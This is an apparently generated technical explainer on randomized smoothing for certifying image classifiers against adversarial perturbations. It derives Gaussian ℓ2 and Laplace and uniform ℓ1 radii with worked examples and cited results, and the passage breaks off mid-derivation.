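# Randomized smoothing as a certified defence for image classifiers: Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise compared

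## What does randomized smoothing do, and what does a certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. It runs an existing classifier, usually a neural network, on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise on every pixel, and the answer is the label returned most often. We can use the size of the majority to calculate a distance within which no change to the image alters the answer, and this guarantee is called a certificate. Its size and the kind of change it covers depend on the noise, which can be Gaussian, Laplace or uniform.

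### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a small change to an image x, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer on x + δ. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) includes the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after noise too faint to see is added. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, notes that such perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance. A classifier can therefore do well on ordinary and mildly noisy test images and still fail against an attacker.

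Most defences are empirical, meaning that they have survived the attacks tried so far. The best known, adversarial training, searches for harmful perturbations during training and adds them to the training set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Such evidence also has a poor record. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, recall the claim that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the picture. Other researchers then built an attack that withstands rotation and rescaling.

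A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those produced by attacks not yet invented. Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because there is an exact formula for the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

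### Three ways to measure a change

A proof needs an exact statement of which changes count as small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of the same length, and three norms measure its size:

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

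An ℓ1 radius of 4 allows an attacker to change four colour values from 0 to 1, or 400 values by 0.01 each. Cohen and colleagues illustrate an ℓ2 radius of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, where an attacker could change one colour value by 255, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. At the same radius, an ℓ2 bound therefore allows much larger changes than an ℓ1 bound when they are spread thinly over the picture, and an ℓ∞ bound allows larger ones still.

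| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour values go from 0 to 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 values move by 8/255 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| A 30 × 30 pixel patch, every value in it moves by 0.5 | 1,350 | 26 | 0.5 |

The strength of a certified radius depends on its norm. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 radius of 1 is a modest guarantee, an ℓ2 radius of 1 is considerably stronger, and an ℓ∞ radius of 1 would cover every possible image.

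### From votes to a radius

The construction involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is the ordinary network, which labels each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g is what the user actually relies on:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest,

where ε is random noise from a chosen smoothing distribution. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns its most frequent label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius R is a distance, in a stated norm, within which g provably keeps its answer.

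Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every colour value of the panda photograph, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda", 6% "gibbon" and the rest as other animals. Then g returns "panda", with p_A = 0.9. The formula of Cohen and colleagues multiplies σ by the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p_A, here 1.28, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.64. No perturbation shorter than that can change g's output. If f labelled 99% of the copies "panda", the radius would be 1.16, and at 60% it would be only 0.13.

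The vote at one image constrains the vote at nearby images because their clouds of noisy copies overlap. Moving the image by δ moves its cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so any region of image space that held 90% of the old cloud must still hold a good part of the new one. This is true for a region of any shape, and hence for any classifier f. The noise in the example is much larger than the perturbations it guards against, with a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, some three hundred times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random changes as drowning out the small adversarial ones.

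In practice, nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so an implementation counts votes to get a statistical lower bound on p_A and uses that instead. The certificate then holds with high probability. In most of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the chance of returning too large a radius for an image was at most 0.1%.

Researchers score a classifier on a test set by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at that radius. Most of the 18-point gap comes from images that the classifier labelled correctly, but with too narrow a majority to certify a radius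 of 0.5. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on the test images under any attack that changes each image by at most r.

### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee applies only to g. The base classifier f, run once on a clean image, is as easy to fool as before, so deploying it without the noise and the vote gives no protection. Even with the vote, g as defined is only approximated in practice, because the vote is estimated by sampling, though the difference is small. Cohen and colleagues observe that an attacker working just inside the radius may bring the vote so close to a tie that the sampling procedure abstains. A wrong answer remains improbable, but an abstention may still do harm in a system that has to respond at once.

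A certificate does not show that the label is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. If f calls 99% of noisy pandas "gibbon", then g returns "gibbon" with a large radius. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because test images have known labels. Images submitted in use have no known label, so the certificate supports a narrower conclusion. If a submitted image is an attacked version of a clean original that lies within R of it, then g gives both the same label, so the attack has not changed g's output, though g may be wrong about both images.

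The third limit is the norm, because a change can be large in ℓ2 without altering what the image shows. A sticker on a stop sign, Anderson and colleagues' example of a visible but inconspicuous attack, leaves the sign legible to a driver. In the table above, a patch covering under 2% of the picture has an ℓ2 length of 26, far outside any radius in the panda example. Rotations and changes of lighting can also change nearly every pixel value by a visible amount. A certificate in one norm also gives a guarantee in the others, but often a very weak one. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on a 224 × 224 colour image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

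### Why the method scales

An exact verifier encodes every layer of a network as a set of constraints, adds the permitted perturbations, and has a solver search for a perturbation that changes the label. For networks built from the common ReLU unit (which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero), this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limits what they can express. Conservative methods, which overestimate the set of outputs each layer can produce, scaled to larger networks. However, they sometimes fail to certify an image that is in fact robust, and they depend on the architecture.

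Verification has improved a good deal since then, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call it an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's rules set a time limit for each question, such as 3.6 minutes in a benchmark of 100 questions, and a tool that doesn't settle a question in time scores nothing for it.

Smoothing avoids all this because its theorem holds for any function f from images to labels, and the radius depends on f only through the vote. One only has to be able to run the network. A network with ten times as many layers takes more compute per run, but the proof stays the same.

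Because the proof uses only the vote shares, the radius has to hold for the most fragile f that could have produced them, and a real network may well withstand larger perturbations. A valid certificate can also be useless because its radius is too small. If f was not trained on noisy images, it tends to label them badly, so p_A is low and the radius shrinks to nothing. Lecuyer and colleagues found near-zero certified accuracy when they left the noise out of training.

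In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet, but there is now at least one other. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network of two billion parameters in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input did. A single run of the network gives a deterministic certificate. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 22.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues had reported 37% at that radius for a much smaller smoothed network, though they used a sample of 500 test images and their guarantee holds only with high probability. The new method also requires every layer to be of a special kind, so smoothing remains the obvious candidate for certifying an arbitrary existing architecture at this scale.

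### Where the guarantee came from

Voting under noise was proposed before anyone had proved a guarantee for it; Cohen and colleagues cite two groups that suggested similar schemes as heuristics in 2017 and 2018. The first proof used differential privacy, a way of randomizing a database query so that altering one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose the noise ensures that a perturbation of a given size can multiply or divide the probability of any label by at most k. The leading label's probability may then fall by a factor of k while the runner-up's rises by the same factor, and the leader still wins if p_A > k²·p_B. Laplace noise provides such a bound for ℓ1 perturbations, and Gaussian noise provides one for ℓ2 with a small extra term. Their system, PixelDP, gave the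 first certificates for a large ImageNet network, with 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy inequality with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and obtained a larger ℓ2 radius from the same Gaussian votes. Both radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues then found R, the largest ℓ2 radius that p_A and p_B can guarantee under Gaussian noise. For any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer.

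## How does Gaussian noise yield a provable ℓ2 radius?

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues converts the vote at an image into a distance. It uses the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, where Φ(a) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts that probability back to a. The 1.28 in the panda example is Φ⁻¹(0.9).

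Suppose that under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, f returns the label c_A with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g returns c_A at x + δ for every δ with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If there are only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shrinks to

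R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also valid with many classes, because the runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A of the vote. With σ = 0.5 it gives these radii:

| p_A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(p_A) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| R | 0 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

The radius grows faster as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.13 to the radius, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.39, and the radius has no upper limit. Cohen and colleagues explain that this is reasonable because Gaussian noise can land anywhere in image space, so f can return c_A with probability 1 only if it returns c_A almost everywhere.

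### Finding the worst classifier

For two classes, the proof starts by fixing a perturbation δ. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer at x + δ if f still returns c_A more than half the time when the noise is centred on x + δ. The proof assumes nothing about f except p_A, so it considers every f that returns c_A with probability p_A around x and finds the one that returns c_A least often around x + δ. If that f still returns c_A more than half the time there, so does the real network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, write this as a minimisation over all functions from images to numbers between 0 and 1, a set that includes the real f.

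There are infinitely many ways to divide image space between two labels, but a lemma that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 finds the worst one directly. It is easiest to see in a toy case where only four noisy pictures are possible:

| Noisy picture | Probability before the shift | Probability after the shift | Ratio, after to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
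| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Suppose f labels some of these pictures "panda", and their total probability before the shift is 0.7. The "panda" vote after the shift is smallest if those pictures are chosen in order of ratio, starting with the lowest, until the total reaches 0.7. This selects pictures 1 and 2, and the vote falls to 0.3. Pictures 1, 3 and 4 also total 0.7 before the shift, but they total 0.8 after it. If the required total were 0.8, f would also label picture 3 "panda" half of the time, and the vote after the shift would be 0.45. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats the general problem in the same way, as a fractional knapsack problem, in which a bag is filled in order of value per unit of weight and items can be cut.

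For continuous noise, densities replace the four probabilities. Let μ_X be the density of the noisy copies of x, and μ_Y the density of the noisy copies of x + δ. Let S be the region where the ratio μ_Y/μ_X is at most t, with t chosen so that S has probability p_A before the shift. By the lemma, no other region with probability p_A before the shift has a smaller probability than S after it.

Any rival region leaves out a part of S that has probability m before the shift and replaces it with a part outside S of equal probability. Inside S the ratio is at most t, so the omitted part has probability at most tm after the shift. Outside S the ratio is above t, so the replacement has probability more than tm after the shift. The rival region therefore gives a larger vote than S.

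Neyman and Pearson asked how best to tell which of two distributions a sample came from, and their answer was to compare the same ratio with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues instead derive the bound for smoothing using Lagrangian duality, where the multiplier on the constraint takes the place of t.

### From the ratio to the radius

For Gaussian noise the ratio has a simple form. Each density is an exponential of a squared distance, and when one divides the other, the squares in z cancel:

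μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( (2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm and δᵀ(z − x) = Σδᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio depends on z only through that quantity, and it rises steadily along δ. The region where it stays below a threshold is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst f is a linear classifier. It returns c_A on the side away from the attack and the other label beyond the boundary.

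The rest of the calculation takes place on a single line, the one through x in the direction of δ. Along that line the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A half-space with probability p_A must therefore have its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the image by δ brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The vote for c_A after the move is

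Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds 1/2 when the expression inside the brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That completes the proof.

In the panda example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the worst f has its boundary 0.64 away from the photograph. A perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the "panda" vote from 90% to no lower than 75%, one of length 0.5 can reduce it to 61%, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to a tie. Noise with a typical length of 194 can leave a certified radius below 1 because that length is spread over 150,528 directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in the one direction the attacker uses.

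### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the regions for c_A and a rival label c_B need not share a single boundary, so the full proof uses two half-spaces. The worst case for c_A is a half-space of probability p_A on the side away from the attack δ. The best case for c_B is a half-space of probability p_B on the far side in the direction of δ. As the image moves by δ, the probability of c_A can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), while that of c_B can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R, which includes a factor of one half because one probability falls while the other rises.

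Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, with the remaining votes spread over other labels. Then

R = 0.25 × (0.25 + 1.28) = 0.38.

At that distance, c_A and c_B each have a probability of about 30% in the worst case. The short form of the formula replaces p_B with 1 − p_A = 0.4, which reduces the radius to 0.13 because it allows for a single rival with all of the remaining 40%. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the full formula can certify an image even when no class has an absolute majority. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.26, whereas the short form gives no certificate.

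Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used the short form in their experiments. It needs a statistical bound on one probability instead of two. They also observed that the votes that did not go to c_A usually went to a single runner-up, so 1 − p_A was a reasonable estimate of p_B. Delattre and colleagues find the full formula more useful at high noise, where the votes are spread over more labels.

### Why the vote cannot guarantee more

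The two earlier proofs are correct, but they certify a smaller radius than can be proved from the same votes. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the differential-privacy formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.20, the Rényi-divergence formula of Li and colleagues gives about 0.52, and the new theorem gives 0.64.

The second theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows by construction that no proof can improve on 0.64 without further information about f. For any δ longer than R, the two-class construction places a flat boundary perpendicular to δ at distance R from x, and f returns c_A on the near side and the other label beyond it. This f has the required p_A at x. But x + δ lies beyond the boundary, so most of its noisy copies do too, and g returns the other label there. With more labels, the construction uses the two half-spaces from the proof.

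Since this works for every δ longer than R, whatever its direction, the perturbations that the vote can rule out form exactly an ℓ2 ball. The region is a ball because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so only the length of δ matters. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses "tight" in this sense, to mean the best certificate obtainable from the prediction probability alone.

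### The true radius of a given network

The construction uses a different f for each δ, but a deployed system has one fixed f. The system's true radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes g's prediction, can therefore be larger than R.

Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, because a Gaussian centred on an input always has most of its mass on the input's side of the boundary. The certified radius is then the exact distance from the input to the boundary.

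They also give an example at the opposite extreme. The "image" is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns "gibbon" between −0.67 and 0.67 and "panda" everywhere else. At x = 0, 50.3% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g returns "panda" with a certified radius of just 0.007. As x moves away from 0 in either direction, fewer noisy copies fall inside the interval, and at x = 2 the "panda" vote is 91%. g therefore returns "panda" for every input, so its true radius is infinite. Adjusting the interval can make the certified radius arbitrarily small.

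Attacks can help show where real networks fall between these cases, because a successful attack proves that the true radius is no larger than the perturbation it found. Earlier attacks looked for a perturbation that made f's average loss over noisy copies large. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, argued that this was the wrong target. They attacked the averaged vote itself, estimating it with up to 128 noise samples at each step. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using more samples made the attack stronger. This narrowed the gap between the accuracy that survived the attack and the certified accuracy, so some of the apparent slack in the certificates had been due to weak attacks.

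The remaining gap could in principle shrink if the proof used more information about f. Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius for base classifiers whose output is known to change slowly with the input, and they report that training on noise tends to produce such networks. But this certificate needs a proven limit on how fast f can change. Computing that limit exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, and estimates that are quick to compute can be very loose. The certificate also requires access to the internals of f, which smoothing otherwise doesn't need.

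### The certificate as a limit on how fast the vote changes

Salman and colleagues proved the same theorem in a second way that many later papers use. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. A classifier cannot be Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer, because its label jumps at every boundary, but the share of votes each class receives under noise changes gradually as the input moves.

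Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a particular label on noisy copies of x. Salman and colleagues showed that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, for every f.

Their argument applies the exchange from the Neyman–Pearson proof to a very small shift. Let Z be the noise divided by σ, and let u be a direction of length 1. As x moves along u, p changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of Z·u, where draws on which f returns another label count as zero. For a given p, this average is largest when f returns the label on exactly the draws with the highest values of Z·u, which again form a half-space. The maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the rate of change of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1/σ.

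The theorem follows from a limit on how much a perturbation can change a label's score, defined as Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability. A perturbation δ can lower the top label's score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise another label's score by at most the same amount, so it closes the gap between them by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. To change the answer, an attacker must close the whole gap, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so ‖δ‖ must be at least σ/2 times the gap. In the example with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the gap is 1.53. At σ = 0.5 it closes by at most 4 per unit of distance, so the radius is again 0.38.

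The transformation by Φ⁻¹ is needed to certify larger radii. Salman and colleagues also bounded the rate of change of the untransformed probability p, at about 0.8/σ, but with that bound alone, even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of at most 0.63σ, or 0.31 at σ = 0.5. A more careful estimate halves the rate, which only doubles this limit. A single rate has to allow for the steepest possible change, which can occur only near p = 1/2. When the vote is close to unanimous, p can change only slowly at first, and the transformed score accounts for this.

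### How much noise to add

Adding more noise does not always increase R. For a fixed p_A, R is proportional to σ, but p_A falls as the noisy copies become harder for f to classify. Suppose p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58. Doubling σ increases the radius only if p_A stays above 0.88. If p_A started at 0.9, it would have to stay above 0.74.

For a linear classifier the two effects cancel exactly, and the radius is the same at every σ. A neural network can gain from more noise because training can teach it to recognise heavily corrupted pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for each of three noise levels on ImageNet. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

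| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The column for radius 0 is the ordinary accuracy of g. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers accuracy by 23 points at radius 0 and by 11 points at radius 0.5, but the σ = 1 classifier still certifies 12% of images at radius 3. The zeros are partly due to sampling. With the 100,000 noisy copies per image that Cohen and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote can prove a radius of only about 3.8σ, so σ = 0.25 cannot reach 1.0 and σ = 0.5 cannot reach 2.0. (The summary table in their paper attributes the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, but the detailed results show that it belongs to σ = 1.) On 500 test images the standard error is around two points, so a gap as small as 49% against 46% is weak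 evidence of a real difference.

No single σ is best at every radius. In this table, σ = 0.25 is the best choice for perturbations of length 0.5, but length 2 requires σ = 1, at which g misclassifies more than half of all clean images. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by changing only how f was trained.

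## How do Laplace and uniform noise yield ℓ1 radii?

The Gaussian proof also works for Laplace and uniform noise when we measure the perturbation δ in the ℓ1 norm. Only the ratio between the noise densities before and after the shift by δ changes, and it is simpler for both noises than for Gaussian noise.

Laplace noise with scale b has the density e^(−|t|/b)/(2b) on each colour value, which peaks sharply at zero and decays exponentially on either side. Uniform noise takes only values between −λ and λ, all equally likely. For a standard deviation of σ, the scales are b = σ/√2 and λ = σ√3. In the panda example, where σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, b = 0.354 and λ = 0.866. Let r be the ℓ1 length of δ.

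### Laplace noise

The noise on each colour value is independent, so the density of a noisy copy z is a product of exponentials. It depends on z only through the ℓ1 distance between z and the image, written ‖z − x‖₁. Dividing the density after the shift by the density before it gives

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( (‖z − x‖₁ − ‖z − x − δ‖₁) / b ).

By the triangle inequality, the two distances differ by at most r. The ratio therefore lies between e^(−r/b) and e^(r/b) at every z.

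It helps to follow the votes against c_A. Call their share the error mass (though c_A need not be the correct label). At x the error mass is at most 1 − p_A. The noisy copies behind those votes occupy some region of image space, and the shift multiplies the probability of any region by at most e^(r/b). So c_A keeps its majority as long as

e^(r/b)(1 − p_A) < 1/2,

and solving for r gives the certified radius

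R = −b ln(2(1 − p_A)).

In the panda example the error mass is 0.1, so it can grow fivefold before it reaches one half, which gives R = 0.354 × ln 5 = 0.57. A perturbation of ℓ1 length 0.3 can raise the error mass to at most 0.23.

R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A alone. Suppose the attacker changes a single colour value, and f returns c_A unless the noise on that value exceeds some threshold. Beyond the threshold, the Laplace density shrinks by the same factor with each equal step outwards, so a shift of r multiplies the tail probability by exactly e^(r/b), and c_A loses its majority when r reaches R.

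Zhang and colleagues rederived this radius from their duality argument and credited it to Teng, Lee and Yuan, who had used the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They also calculated the guaranteed vote for perturbations longer than R, which is e^(−r/b)/(4(1 − p_A)). In the panda example, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce the "panda" vote to 15%.

The differential-privacy condition of Lecuyer and colleagues, p_A > k²·p_B with k = e^(r/b), gives only R = (b/2) ln(p_A/p_B), or 0.39 for the panda with p_B = 0.1. At that radius k = 3, so the bound allows "panda" to fall from 90% to 30% while "gibbon" rises from 10% to 30%. This is impossible with only two labels, because together they would receive just 60% of the votes.

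With many labels, the privacy formula can be the better one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves a certificate for Laplace noise whose scale may differ from one colour value to the next. When all the scales equal b, it becomes

R = max{ (b/2) ln(p_A/p_B), −b ln(1 − p_A + p_B) }.

The first expression is the privacy formula. The second comes from bounding the error mass after the shift. Class c_A keeps at least 1 − e^(r/b)(1 − p_A) of the vote, the runner-up has at most e^(r/b)p_B, and R is the shift length at which these bounds are equal. The theorem calls its scale parameter a variance, but the density in the proof shows that it is b. If p_B = 1 − p_A, the second expression reduces to the two-class radius. *TSS* (2020), which certifies classifiers against image transformations, gives it for Laplace noise on a single number.

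For the scattered vote from the Gaussian section (p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1) at σ = 0.5, the privacy expression gives an ℓ1 radius of 0.32 and the other expression gives 0.25. The two-class formula, which does not use p_B, gives only 0.08.

### Uniform noise

Uniform noise spreads the noisy copies of x evenly over a cube centred on x with sides of length 2λ. Moving the image by δ moves the cube by δ. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) divides image space into four regions: points in only the original cube, only the shifted cube, both, or neither.

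The worst f returns c_A everywhere in the region only in the old cube, because those votes disappear after the shift, and never returns it in the region only in the new cube. The density in the overlap stays the same, so votes there carry over. c_A can therefore lose at most the share of the old cube that lies outside the new one.

A noisy copy lies in that part if the noise on some colour value i falls within |δᵢ| of one end of its range, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that this happens for at least one value is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, r/(2λ). After the shift, c_A has at least p_A − r/(2λ) of the vote, which is more than one half if

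r < R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

For the panda this is 2 × 0.866 × 0.4 = 0.69.

An attacker who changes one colour value by r removes exactly r/(2λ) of the overlap, so the radius is again the largest that p_A can guarantee. Spreading the same total change over several values removes less. With r = 0.5, c_A can lose up to 29% of the votes if one value changes, and up to 25% if ten values change by 0.05 each. Each changed value multiplies the overlap by 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ), and *TSS* uses the exact product of these factors in its certificate, which takes p_B into account. Bounding the product as above turns the *TSS* condition into an ℓ1 radius of λ(p_A − p_B).

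### Why a uniform radius stops at λ

Under uniform noise, even a unanimous vote (p_A = 1) certifies a radius of at most R = λ. Such a vote means that f returns "panda" throughout the cube around the photograph, but it gives no information about f outside the cube. If an attacker changes one colour value by λ, half of the new cube lies outside the old one. If f returns "gibbon" everywhere in that half, the vote is tied. Drawing more noisy copies cannot raise the limit, because they all fall inside the original cube. Gaussian and Laplace noise can take any value, so their radii have no such limit.

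Lee and colleagues gave the uniform certificate as a warm-up example, called its radius inadequate for this reason, and ran no experiments with it. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) later used the same certificate to get the strongest ℓ1 results of the time.

Because of this ceiling, certifying a large radius requires large noise. To certify an ℓ1 radius of 4, λ must exceed 4, so σ must exceed 2.3, and the noise added to a colour value between 0 and 1 spans a range wider than −4 to 4. Yang and colleagues therefore trained models at noise levels up to σ = 3.5 for noise with cube-shaped level sets (the surfaces on which its density is constant), but only up to 1.5 for other types of noise.

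### One method for all three noises

Yang and colleagues derive the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform radii with what they call the differential method, even though the proofs for the three kinds of noise look unrelated. The method generalises the second proof of the Gaussian theorem, by Salman and colleagues. It bounds how fast the error mass can grow when the image moves slightly, then adds up these small steps.

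Suppose the error mass is currently p. Among all base classifiers with that error mass, and all directions of ℓ1 length 1, let s(p) be the highest rate at which the error mass can rise per unit of distance. This rate depends on the noise and the norm but not on the network. The error mass starts at 1 − p_A, and c_A loses its majority when the error mass reaches 1/2. Since it never rises faster than s(p), it must travel a distance of at least

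R = ∫ dp/s(p), with p running from 1 − p_A to 1/2.

The same calculation gives the shortest time in which a car can cover a road if the speed limit changes along the way.

To find s(p), we need the worst direction and the worst f. For a given f, the rate is linear in the direction, so its maximum over the ℓ1 ball is at a corner, where a single colour value changes. If the noise is independent across colour values, only the noise on that value affects the density ratio.

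Let h be the density of this noise and F its distribution function, so that F(a) is the probability that the noise falls below a. If the image moves by a small amount ε, the density at noise value t changes by a factor of h(t − ε)/h(t). For Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, the logarithm of h is concave: its graph never curves upwards. Under that condition, the factor never decreases as t increases. By the same greedy reasoning as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst f makes all its errors in the upper tail of the noise, beyond a threshold a whose tail has probability p. The movement pushes a strip of width ε and height h(a) across the threshold, so the error mass rises at the rate

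s(p) = h(a), where F(a) = 1 − p.

The integral is now easy. When the threshold moves by a small distance da, the tail changes by h(a)da, and dividing by s(p) = h(a) leaves just da. The threshold starts at F⁻¹(p_A), where the tail holds 1 − p_A, and it reaches 0 when the tail holds one half. The radius is the distance between these two points:

R = F⁻¹(p_A).

The certified ℓ1 radius is therefore the threshold that the noise on a single colour value falls below with probability p_A. For Laplace noise, s(p) = p/b, and the integral is b ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))), the same radius as before. For uniform noise, the density is 1/(2λ) everywhere in the cube, so s(p) is constant and the radius grows in proportion to p_A − 1/2.

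Adding up worst-case rates can give too small a radius, because the f that loses votes fastest at the start of the path may not be the one that loses them fastest later. That does not happen here, because a single threshold on one colour value is the worst f at every step. Yang and colleagues say that in general the method is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. They compared it with an exact calculation for a noise whose density falls exponentially with ℓ2 distance. The method's radius was very slightly too small in 2 and 4 dimensions, but indistinguishable from the exact one in 32 and 1,024.

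The method also handles noise that is not independent across colour values. One of their examples has a density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute noise value in the image. A small change to one colour value affects this density only where that value has the largest noise. With d colour values, the probability that a given one has the largest noise and that the noise is positive is 1/(2d). The errors of the worst f fill this region first, then fall in places where the density doesn't change. The growth rate is therefore constant at 1/(2dλ), and the radius is 2dλ(p_A − 1/2), which is linear in p_A like the uniform radius. It stays linear until the error mass falls below 1/(2d), about 0.000003 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Below that, the unbounded tail lets the radius grow without limit.

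The same rate bound gives a better Laplace certificate than the one with two expressions. As in the proof by Salman and colleagues, the radius is half the gap between the top two labels' scores, with F⁻¹(p) as the score:

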